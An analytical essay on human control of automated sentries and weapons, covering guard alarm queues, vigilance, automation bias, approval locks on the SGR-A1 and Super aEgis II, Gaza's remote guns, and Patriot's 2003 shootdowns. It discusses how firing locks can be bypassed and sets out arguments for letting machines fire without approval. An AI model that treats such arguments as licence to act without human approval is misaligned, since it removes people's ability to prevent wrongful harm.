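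The model is crude. If every assessment took exactly three minutes, the average wait would be half as long. A thunderstorm that sets off ten robots together would make it longer. The formula also assumes that robots keep raising new alarms while their earlier ones wait, but an MDARS robot on random patrol stops patrolling after an alarm until the guard has dealt with it. If it also raises no new alarms during that time, the average wait with 36 robots falls to about nine minutes, but about three of the 36 are off patrol at any moment.

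Even with these adjustments, one guard could not handle 255 robots. At one alarm every two hours per robot, they would produce more than six hours of assessment work every hour. Even at the MDARS limit of one nuisance or false alarm per eight-hour shift, 255 outdoor robots would produce about 32 alarms an hour, or 96 minutes of work. At that same rate per robot, one guard could manage 80 robots if an average wait of three minutes is acceptable. But the contract for the indoor prototype also allowed one navigation failure per robot per shift. If each of those also took three minutes, 80 robots would take up all the guard's time.

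The claim is more plausible for fixed sensors, which Carroll and colleagues include in the 255. If alarms are to fill only half of a guard's time, each of the 255 devices can raise only about one a day. A sensor on a locked bunker door might stay within that limit, but a robot in a yard with many foxes probably would not.

The host can also run several Operator Stations, and sharing the alarms between guards works better than dividing up the robots. If two guards each handled 20 robots, the average alarm would wait three minutes. If they shared a single queue for all 40 robots, the average would fall to one minute, because neither guard would sit idle while the other had a backlog.

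### Attention on a long watch

The formula assumes that the guard performs as well at three in the morning as at the start of her shift. Psychologists have doubted this since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth found that radar operators in Britain detected fewer targets the longer they watched. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research from Mackworth's first major laboratory studies, published in 1948, which found the same decline for brief signals.

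*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* summarises earlier findings that the drop in performance typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. How far performance falls depends on the task. In the experiment in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, participants had to hold back a key press whenever a rare signal appeared. Their accuracy fell from 59% in the first of four blocks to 50% in the last under high demand, but stayed at about 65% throughout under low demand.

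A guard who detects fewer intruders late in a watch may be seeing less well (in signal detection theory, her sensitivity has fallen) or may have become more reluctant to call something an intruder (her own threshold has risen). Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that a falling detection rate is not enough to show which has happened, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes research that attributes much of the decline to caution. The cause matters to an employer because a sharper picture might help a guard whose sensitivity has fallen but would do little for one who no longer expects anything to happen. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, regard the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its cause as still unexplained.

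These experiments apply most directly to people who must find the target themselves, such as the Border Patrol's camera operators. An MDARS guard avoids most of that work because the robot watches the empty aisles for hours and calls her. This is an advantage, but it makes her depend on the alarms, and her experience with past alarms will affect how she treats the next one.

### When the system cries wolf

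If most of a system's alarms are false, people tend to stop responding to them, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Researchers call relying too much on an automated aid misuse, and relying on it too little disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises this research, names false alarms as a frequent cause of disuse.

A guard who behaves this way has understandable reasons. At the depot, where about 98% of the robot's alarms are false, she could dismiss every alarm without looking and be right 98% of the time, but she would let every intruder through. If she checks every alarm at three minutes each, she spends more than two and a half hours for each intruder she finds. With two intrusions a month, she may check alarms for weeks without finding anyone.

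Laird and colleagues do not settle why the guards at Anniston refused to run MDARS. False alarms may be the reason here too, since the sensor kept reporting intruders in an empty building, but short training, an unhelpful map or worry about their jobs could have put them off just as easily.

Making each alarm quicker to check would save the guard time without causing the robot to miss more intruders, as a higher alarm threshold does. If a short video clip lets the guard recognise a fox in 15 seconds, the guard spends less than a quarter of an hour checking alarms for each real intruder, even though the robot raises just as many false alarms.

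### When the guard believes the machine too readily

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, produces the opposite mistake. It can lead a guard to act on a wrong alert, for instance by treating the mechanic as a gunman because the software labelled his pipe a rifle. Psychologists call this an error of commission. Automation bias can also cause an error of omission, in which she overlooks a real intruder because no alert came.

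In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how much about 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on advice. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge each one friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time.

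People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least AI background and 16% for those with the most. With an AI adviser, people who had got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

Switching to the advised answer was not necessarily an error, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants also had good reason to want help, since in practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of who follows advice than of who follows it too much.

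In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

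Training plausibly explains the gap, though Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. Cadets were no more likely than the other group to follow correct AI advice. Both groups failed to do so in about 45% of trials, perhaps because they distrusted the machine or were confident in their own first answer. Teaching guards to doubt wrong labels may therefore not make them more likely to accept correct ones.

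Neither experiment tested errors of omission, which are especially important for a sentry because the guard seldom looks where no alarm has sounded. Nor did participants have to work through a backlog at the end of a night shift. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and possibly dependent on the task, so a hurried guard would not necessarily defer more.

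### How the screen steers the decision

The layout of the guard's screen influences her judgement. On the MDARS console, the map automatically centres on the robot with the highest-ranked event. She can split the screen to show up to four maps, so with five events open she cannot see them all at once. Whoever wrote the ranking has largely decided what she will look at first. Ranking intrusion alarms above flat batteries is sensible, but it does not help her reach a real intrusion alarm sooner when it is waiting behind ten set off by foxes.

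Recommendations also affect experts' decisions. In the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants without a recommendation kept a cautious threshold for saying yes. Interfaces built around a recommendation lowered that threshold as much for experts as for novices, even though the experts were better at telling the cases apart. A label such as "armed person" on a sentry's console could have the same effect.

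One remedy is to show the guard the picture and ask for her judgement before revealing the label. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding before seeing the advice reduces over-reliance. But if this extra step added a minute to each assessment, the average wait with 20 robots would rise from three minutes to eight. An owner who wants more independent judgement may therefore have to give each guard fewer robots.

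The effort needed to disagree with the system also affects a guard's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working on an annotation task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If a guard can confirm an intruder with one click but has to fill in a form to reject one, some false alarms will be confirmed as real. Some real intruders will be recorded as false alarms if the form is required for confirmation instead. It takes almost no extra design work to give both answers the same number of clicks.

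Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers an alarm. The MDARS engineers planned for an empty guard post. If an exception needed a person, the host telephoned a designated individual and played a spoken warning, and that person could dial in by modem and take control. The call helps only if the system can detect that the post is empty, so it would not help a guard who is at her desk with 36 robots while alarms wait for half an hour. A time limit would cover both cases by passing each alarm to a second person if the first has not opened it within, say, two minutes. Closing old alarms automatically would also clear the queue, but the log would then need to record whether a guard or a timer dismissed each one.

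## Human in the loop: no force without a person's approval

An armed sentry with a human in the loop does not fire when nobody answers an alarm, so an intruder may get away. Designers accept that risk so that a wrong label cannot lead to a shooting unless a person also makes a mistake.

### From detection to a shot

The SGR-A1, the armed sentry built for the Korean border, shows how approval works in practice. Samsung Techwin's *Intelligent Surveillance & Security Systems*, an undated sales brochure that calls the gun the SGR-1, describes two camera units that work independently. One keeps searching the ground while the other follows a single target and measures its distance with a laser. Either the software or the operator can choose that target. An optional weapon station adds a stabilised mount that aims a gun.

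The sentry sends the picture by optical fibre or radio to a control console, where a person takes over. The operator speaks to the intruder through the sentry's audio equipment, watches how he reacts and decides whether to fire, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Each SGR-A1 reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

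The spoken challenge warns the person and helps the operator learn more. A mechanic carrying a pipe can answer, hold up his badge or put the pipe down, giving the operator information she could not get from the camera. She would learn less from his silence, since he might be deaf or not understand the language. Not all sentries have the equipment to issue a challenge. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* noted in 2007 that the SGR-A1 seemed to lack speakers and microphones, whereas Samsung's brochure offers an acoustic device for talking to people at a distance.

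How long the operator has to decide depends mostly on how far away the machine detects the intruder. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, gives the SGR-A1's detection range as two miles by day and one mile at night, and the range of its gun as 800 metres. A man walking towards it at four feet per second would need about 33 minutes by day, or 11 at night, to come within range of the gun. Running at five metres per second, he would need about eight minutes by day and just under three at night. Hills and trees would shorten these times, but an operator facing one person on foot would often have time to check again before deciding.

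An operator cannot take her time deciding if the intruder is already shooting. Velez-Green, who favours letting sentry guns fire without waiting for approval, notes that a split second can decide whether a sniper gets another shot. He also expects that simultaneous intrusions would overwhelm the operators, and the waiting times for a single guard support this expectation.

### Where the lock sits

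A robotic sentry needs a lock that keeps its gun from firing until the operator approves. The simplest lock is a software setting that makes the program wait. Anyone with the right password can change the setting in seconds, perhaps from another building, and the gun looks the same afterwards. A programming fault could also let the gun fire without approval.

A key switch on the console is harder to bypass than a software setting, but only if it physically interrupts the firing circuit. If the switch only sends a signal to the software, the software still controls whether the weapon fires.

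The gun can also require a separate fire command. If that command is not tied to a particular target, the operator may approve a shot at one man and the gun may shoot another who runs past him, because the tracker has switched between them. A careful design would tie each approval to one tracked target and cancel it after a few seconds or as soon as the tracker loses that target.

All these locks restrain a machine that is otherwise ready to fire. A report-only sentry doesn't need a lock because it has no weapon, and a gun cannot fire automatically if nothing connects its trigger to the tracking computer. To change either machine, somebody would have to install and test new hardware, which takes time and which an inspector could find. Leaving a capability out is therefore a stronger safeguard than disabling it, although it could still be added later. Samsung's brochure, for example, advertises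 a universal gun mount for a system that customers can also buy unarmed.

### Could the SGR-A1 fire by itself?

A long dispute about the SGR-A1 centres on whether the robot lacked the ability to fire without human approval or had that ability disabled. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built it, said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from the word "should" that the robot was able to make the decision. The inference is weak, because an engineer whose gun had no automatic mode could have said the same thing.

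*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, states more directly that either a soldier or the robot itself, in a fully automatic mode, could fire the gun. But it is a study of ethics and risk, not a test of the SGR-A1. Velez-Green also lists several news organisations that described an autonomous mode. Several such accounts are little better evidence than one unless they had separate sources, since reporters often repeat one another's descriptions of a weapon they cannot examine.

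Samsung denied that its robots had an automatic mode. According to a 2007 Popular Science article that Velez-Green cites, the company insisted that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad press about killer robots. The company did have a motive to deny it, but that does not show that the denial was false.

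The brochure is consistent with the denial. It mentions automatic operation for tracking, but it describes the weapon station as a means of "remote operation", with the operator providing the "suppression" from a firing control at the console. Samsung was also offering the system to airports and power plants, so the brochure may not cover every feature of an army version. Human Rights Watch (2012), which had good reason to stress the danger, called the robot a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon but still described it as firing only on a human's command.

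The public evidence therefore suggests that the robot ordinarily operated with a human in the loop, but it does not rule out an automatic mode that was never used. The machine could already choose and follow a target, and its gun fired on an electronic command from the console, so automatic fire may have required changing only the source of that command. TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reported in 2013 that experts thought an operator could hack the robot to make lethal decisions itself.

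Sources disagree even on where the SGR-A1 was deployed. Gizmodo's *South Korea's DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* reported in 2010 that South Korea was testing one in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas, with its weapons controlled from a remote command centre. SIPRI, which lists the gun as retired, says South Korea never deployed it there because the 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone. That reasoning is weak, because both Koreas have kept armed guard posts in the zone despite the ban. SIPRI does report experimental deployments in Afghanistan and Iraq.

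### A gun whose buyers asked for a lock

There is less dispute about the Super aEgis II, because its South Korean maker, DODAAM, has acknowledged that it has an automatic mode. The turret, which DODAAM finished developing in 2010, carries a 12.7-millimetre machine gun and can reportedly detect a person three kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. According to SIPRI, it was originally designed to carry out every step by itself, including questioning and warning the intruder through a speech system.

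Prospective buyers worried that the gun would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a choice of three modes. In the human-in-the-loop mode, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual input before it can shoot. The other two modes put the operator on the loop or out of the loop. DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the human-in-the-loop mode.

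The buyers had practical reasons for caution. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly use the turret to protect air bases and other important sites, where most people within range are likely to be staff, contractors and delivery drivers. The sensors recognise people mainly by heat and movement, which cannot distinguish a mechanic from an attacker. But DODAAM's statement describes only what its customers had selected at the time. The turret still has the other two modes, and customers could switch to one of them in an emergency, when the pressure to do so would be greatest.

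### South Korea's plans for a border with fewer soldiers

The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* describes South Korea's March 2026 plan to rebuild one of 11 guard posts in the DMZ that it had demolished under an agreement with North Korea. Soldiers lived in the old post, but the new one, due in 2029, will have none in peacetime. Cameras, laser sensors and a radar that penetrates foliage will watch the area continuously, and the weapons will include remotely controlled machine guns and grenade launchers.

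The article does not specify who will authorise a shot, though "remote-controlled" implies an operator. South Korean troops currently respond with warning broadcasts and warning shots when North Korean soldiers cross the border line. An operator could do both from a distance, but would have to judge the soldiers' reaction through a camera.

A shortage of recruits is driving these plans. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the active force fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, and that the defence ministry wants to cut the troops at guard posts near the DMZ from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. Along a border of 250 kilometres, the average would fall from 88 soldiers per kilometre to 24. If they worked in three equal shifts, about eight would be on duty per kilometre at any time, including cooks and commanders.

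Hwang (2026) reports in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* that the first units dedicated to guarding the border will start work in October 2027. The army will upgrade the surveillance equipment by 2028 and add an AI system for managing border operations by 2033, according to UA.News' *South Korea plans border guard brigades*. Those dates may slip, since The Asia Business Daily reported in April 2026 that the ministry had about 1% of the graphics processors it needed for its AI plans.

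None of these announcements proposes automatic firing. Financial News (2026) reports that Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back spoke of an AI-based surveillance system. But if the troop cuts leave fewer operators to answer the same number of alarms, operators will take longer to respond to each one, and commanders will have a stronger reason to let the guns fire before an operator approves.

### The guns on the Gaza fence

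Israel's remotely fired guns along the Gaza fence have killed people, so they offer evidence of how approval works in practice. The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* described the system, called Sentry Tech, in 2010. Machine guns stood on towers every few hundred metres. In a distant operations room, female soldiers aged 19 and 20 watched screens for anyone suspicious approaching the fence. An officer decided whether to authorise a shot and, if so, the operator aimed and fired with a joystick.

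Cameras and sensors extended the operator's view and motors moved the gun, but she identified the target herself. The Times of Israel's *Remote patrol* describes unmanned vehicles that drove preset routes to cover the gaps between the cameras, and that an operator could stop for a closer look.

The army admitted killing at least two Palestinians with the system in December 2009. It refused to give a total, which Israeli media put at several dozen. Critics accused the army of firing on civilians who entered an unmarked closed zone, up to 300 metres deep, inside the fence. An officer's approval could not settle that complaint, because if the rule for shooting covers people who pose no threat, an officer who applies it correctly will still authorise wrongful shootings.

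On 7 October 2023 the system failed to protect the border. PBS reports that more than a thousand fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian militant group, broke through a 40-mile barrier equipped with remotely controlled machine guns and advanced surveillance. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) reports that Hamas killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251.

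Few soldiers were nearby to make up for the failure. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* describes the fence as almost unmanned. According to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, an army investigation found that a single soldier was guarding the base at Nahal Oz, a few hundred yards from Gaza, when about 250 attackers took it. Israel National News reports that 53 soldiers were killed there and ten were kidnapped, seven of them women who had watched the border on screens.

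Jones and Pinfold also describe an earlier failure that did not involve the guns. In the summer of 2023, the border watchers reported that Hamas was training to destroy border posts. One junior watcher wrote three reports about unusual exercises close to the barrier. Senior intelligence officers dismissed such warnings as alarmist or said the exercises were meant to maintain skills and morale. The watchers had assessed the danger better than their superiors, who had the authority to act on it.

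### A working link and people nearby

A remotely fired gun works only if its sensors, communications link, machinery, operator and commander are all available at the same moment. If each is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 95% of the time (0.99^5), but during an attack they may well fail together. If one room controls many guns, losing that room disables all of them. Israel National News reports that an army inquiry after 7 October listed the locations of the surveillance rooms among the weak points.

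Designers have to decide in advance what an armed machine does when it loses contact with its operator. SIPRI reports that published details of Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down missiles aimed at vehicles, suggest that it shuts itself off if it loses contact while mounted on an unmanned vehicle. A sentry that did the same would stop defending its sector. The alternative is to let it fire by itself until contact returns, but then it would use force without a person's approval, and nobody could correct it.

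A second communications link and a second control room would help, but people must still be able to reach the site to guard the operators, repair the equipment and take over if the gun does not fire. Samsung's brochure describes the operator using the gun while "strike teams are en-route to the area". South Korea's plan for an empty guard post also depends on how quickly soldiers can get there, and the reduction to 6,000 troops could slow their arrival.

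### What makes approval a real decision

Even when the link works and the operator is at her desk, she may do little more than press a button. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a Washington hearing where critics argued that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. To have control, a person also needs time, information and the ability to challenge the machine's proposal.

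People in a hurry may accept more errors. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that users would follow a faulty AI system instead of overriding it. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would then accept about three quarters of them. The experiment did not involve armed sentries, and other research on time pressure has given mixed results, but a buyer could still measure how many wrong targets operators approve at the speed they would have to work.

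The operator should have information that doesn't depend on the machine's own conclusion. Live video is only partly independent, because it comes from the same camera the software uses. If the software reports a man with a rifle, the operator may notice that the object has a bend in it and isn't a rifle. But if the image is too coarse to show the bend, she will make the same mistake as the software. A list of the night-shift staff, a call to the gate, or the man's answer to a challenge could correct that mistake.

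The operator must also be able to refuse. Although refusing only requires her to do nothing, a young soldier whose officer has just authorised a shot may not feel free to hold back. The National, citing Haaretz, reported that no operator on the Gaza fence had failed to shoot a target whom the army called "incriminated". This may be because every authorisation was sound or because operators did not think they could refuse. An army could find out more by including mistaken authorisations in exercises and counting how often operators object.

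The Conversation's *Killer robots already exist, and they've been here a very long time* goes further and regards the human approver as "ethical cover" for what is really a mechanical act. This description fits an operator with three seconds, one blurred picture and an impatient commander fairly well, but not one with ten minutes and a patrol on the radio. The log would show a human approval in both cases.

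### Does approval prevent wrongful shootings?

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, begins with a mistake Ramos made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

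Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep the decision to use force. Ramos argues that ground combat depends on judging intentions in confusing surroundings, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Software compares sensor data with patterns it has learned, and Ramos argues that more data will not turn this into judgement. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler, but a fence that civilians approach is more like the roadside because people's intentions there are hard to judge.

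The argument against requiring a person's approval is that people can judge badly under stress. Lin and colleagues argued that robots would be free of the fear and anger that lead soldiers to overreact or take revenge, and that a robot only has to do better than soldiers. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, mistaking it for an attacking combat aircraft. According to SIPRI, the ship's computer system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, believed it was descending towards them.

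Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-recognition experiments on automation bias, argues in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that weapons that steer themselves to a target have generally made civilian deaths less likely than the area bombing of the Second World War did. He considers commanders who trust their screens too much a greater danger. A missile that homes in on a radar is more precise than area bombing, but its success is weak evidence that a sentry can pick out the one dangerous person at a fence.

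Recent deaths from autonomous weapons do not settle the matter either. *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*, published by Digital Trends, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine on 6 July 2026. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station, and its software chose the exact object to hit. The drone missed that object and exploded nearby, so the civilians might have died even if a person had approved the same target.

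Comparing the same armed robot with and without human approval resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose the depot robot had a gun that could fire only at its own detections. Without approval, each of its 100 false alarms a month could become a shooting. If the guard wrongly approved one false alarm in 1,000, the robot would wrongly shoot someone about every ten months. If tiredness or a misleading label raised her error rate to one in 100, it would do so about once a month. No sensible owner would accept either rate, but some approval is always safer for the mechanic than none, because in this design the guard's approval can only prevent shootings the robot would otherwise carry out.

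That reasoning fails when the operator can choose targets herself, as on the Gaza fence, because her mistakes add shootings that the software would not have proposed. It also fails if the owner relies on the operator to catch errors and so lowers the alarm threshold or arms a robot that would otherwise have been unarmed.

Ramos suggests that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan. On a sentry, such software could block a shot that a person had already approved, for instance if the target had raised his arms, a gesture the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise. The operator would then have to look again before firing. The check would take a few seconds, which she might not have against a sniper.

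## Human on the loop: the machine acts unless a person stops it

An operator who must approve every shot needs time to look, and a fast missile may hit before she has finished. Navies dealt with this by letting a gun fire on its own unless a supervising sailor stops it.

### Phalanx, a ship's last defence

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar. It protects a ship from missiles that get past its other defences. According to the US Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the gun first went to sea in 1980 and can, by itself, search for and detect an object, evaluate the threat, track it, fire, and then assess whether it has destroyed the target. At 4,500 rounds a minute, it empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds.

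The crew makes its main decisions before any missile appears. It chooses when to switch the gun to automatic mode, and the gun then fires only at objects that meet preset criteria, such as high speed and a course towards the ship. The supervisor can still order the gun to hold fire or take it out of automatic mode, but cannot recall rounds already in the air.

The US Army protects bases with a land version, the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM), which Naval Sea Systems Command describes as an adaptation of Phalanx. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 briefing for the US Congress, notes that C-RAM has to detect, target and fire too quickly for an operator to take part. It suggests that such defences have drawn little protest because people have fixed in advance where, when and at what the gun may shoot, and the gun can do little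 else. US weapons policy has an exemption for defending fixed sites in this way. The gun also doesn't have to tell intruders from staff, because its targets are projectiles in flight.

In a 2004 fact file, the US Navy describes the Phalanx gun as automatic against missiles and aircraft but "man-in-the-loop" against small fast boats and helicopters. The manufacturer, RTX, says on its web page *Last line of defense* that the newer version has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before engaging it. A boat travelling at 20 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover two kilometres, which gives the operator time to check whether the people aboard are fishermen.

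### The time available for a veto

The time a supervisor has to stop an engagement is at most:

veto window = distance ÷ speed − machine delay − human reaction time

The distance runs from where the machine first detects the target to where the target can do harm. The machine delay is the time the software takes to classify the target and show it on the screen. The reaction time is how long the supervisor takes to understand the situation and press stop.

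A missile first seen two kilometres away and flying at 300 metres per second arrives in under seven seconds. A person first seen 400 metres away and walking at 1.5 metres per second takes almost four and a half minutes. The table is based on an assumed two seconds for the machine and two for the supervisor. Two seconds is quick for a supervisor who has to interpret an image.

| Target | Speed | First seen at | Time to arrive | Veto window |
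|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 300 m/s | 2,000 m | 6.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Vehicle | 15 m/s | 400 m | 27 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Person running | 5 m/s | 400 m | 80 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Person walking | 1.5 m/s | 400 m | 4 min 27 s | 4 min 23 s |

The time available is actually less than 2.7 seconds, because the gun has to hit the missile well before it reaches the ship. If the gun must open fire while the missile is still a kilometre away, the missile covers the first kilometre in 3.3 seconds, so the four-second delay leaves no time. In practice, the supervisor then controls Phalanx by deciding when to switch it to automatic, and by switching it back when friendly aircraft are due.

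These figures are upper limits. A gun that fires as soon as it has classified a target leaves the supervisor no time to veto, however slowly the target is moving, so the designer has to make the gun wait. But a gun that can wait four minutes for a veto can also wait four minutes for approval. For a person on foot, the two designs differ mainly in whether the gun fires when nobody responds, and the person's walking speed is no reason to prefer the design that fires. An owner who lacks staff might still prefer it, but for reasons of money or recruitment.

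### Attackers who shorten the window

People who favour supervised fire can reply that a serious attack would involve more than a lone man walking towards a fence. He might have a rifle or a truck, or bring a hundred others.

A truck travelling at 15 metres per second leaves the operator only 23 seconds, which is enough for someone already looking at the right screen but not for someone with a queue of other alarms. The owner of a fixed site can lengthen this time. A camera that detects the truck at two kilometres gives the operator more than two minutes, and concrete blocks that force drivers to slow to five metres per second triple the time a truck takes to pass through the stretch where the blocks are placed.

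A rifle leaves the operator less time to intervene, because the man does not have to come as close. If he can shoot accurately from 300 metres, he has to walk only 100 metres after the sentry first sees him, which takes 67 seconds. If he is already within range when the sentry sees him, the operator may have no time at all. This is the strongest argument for letting a ground sentry fire by itself, but it does not justify letting the sentry fire at everyone who approaches on foot. A gun that returned fire only at the source of a shot would have a fairly narrow target description, somewhat like Phalanx's, although it could still hit a guard who was shooting back.

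Large groups are harder for an operator to handle. Ten people walking towards the fence together leave one operator about 26 seconds for each person. At the same speed and distance, the roughly 250 attackers who took the Israeli base at Nahal Oz would have left her about one second for each. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system over some 35 years, is wary of automatic fire, but in *Patriot Wars* (2017) he accepts that a mass missile attack clearly requires it because operators could not keep up.

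With a crowd of armed attackers, however, the operator can see that an attack is under way without examining each man separately. She could let the guns fire within one sector for one minute while she watches them. The guns would then enter supervised mode only after a person had decided that the situation called for it, much as a ship's crew switches on Phalanx. Still, no one would separately assess a farm worker running away through that sector, so the permission should be short and the sector small. The reply therefore supports a supervised mode that a person turns on in an emergency much more than one left on every night.

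### Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, and can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and the software is more likely to misidentify what it detects. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance ruled out the automatic mode. Crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, and Hawley considers the Army's resulting confidence in it unwarranted.

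In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the software of a Patriot missile system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they launched a missile that killed both airmen. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, including the missile's flight.

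The crew had a minute, far longer than a Phalanx supervisor gets, but they had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the first challenge, but it had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.

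The British board of inquiry counted all of these as contributory factors, along with the airspace procedures and the rules of engagement. It also criticised the classification criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and happened to match the descending Tornado. The threat from Iraq would have justified much narrower criteria. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

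US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the command's finding that the crew that fired had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. If that is right, the mistake lay largely in settings and rules that other people had chosen before the Tornado took off. People exercise most of their control over a supervised weapon through such earlier choices.

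After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The first available launcher fired automatically. Its missile searched for a target with its own seeker and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

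Commanders had tried to put a person back in the loop, but the step they chose for approving fire was also the step for preparing to fire. A separate fire command would have let the officer prepare without shooting.

Central Command's published summary gives a somewhat different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile, the command centre made the same mistake, and a second battery did too seconds later. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the summary did not specify which ones. The two accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire. In both, people treated a wrong track as real, and agreement between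 operators looking at similar radar data was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

According to Central Command, no one was disciplined over the F/A-18. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile after launch. He thought this was unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Very few errors, and still too many

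The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended; eight engagements succeeded and one probably did. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

That ratio is close to the imaginary depot's 5,000 harmless movements for each intrusion, and it had a similar effect. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, one for every 20,500 sorties, which is an error rate of about 0.005%. But those aircraft accounted for two of its 11 engagements, the 18% that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A sentry gun guarding a fence that many harmless people approach would have the same problem, and its targets would probably be less distinctive than ballistic missiles.

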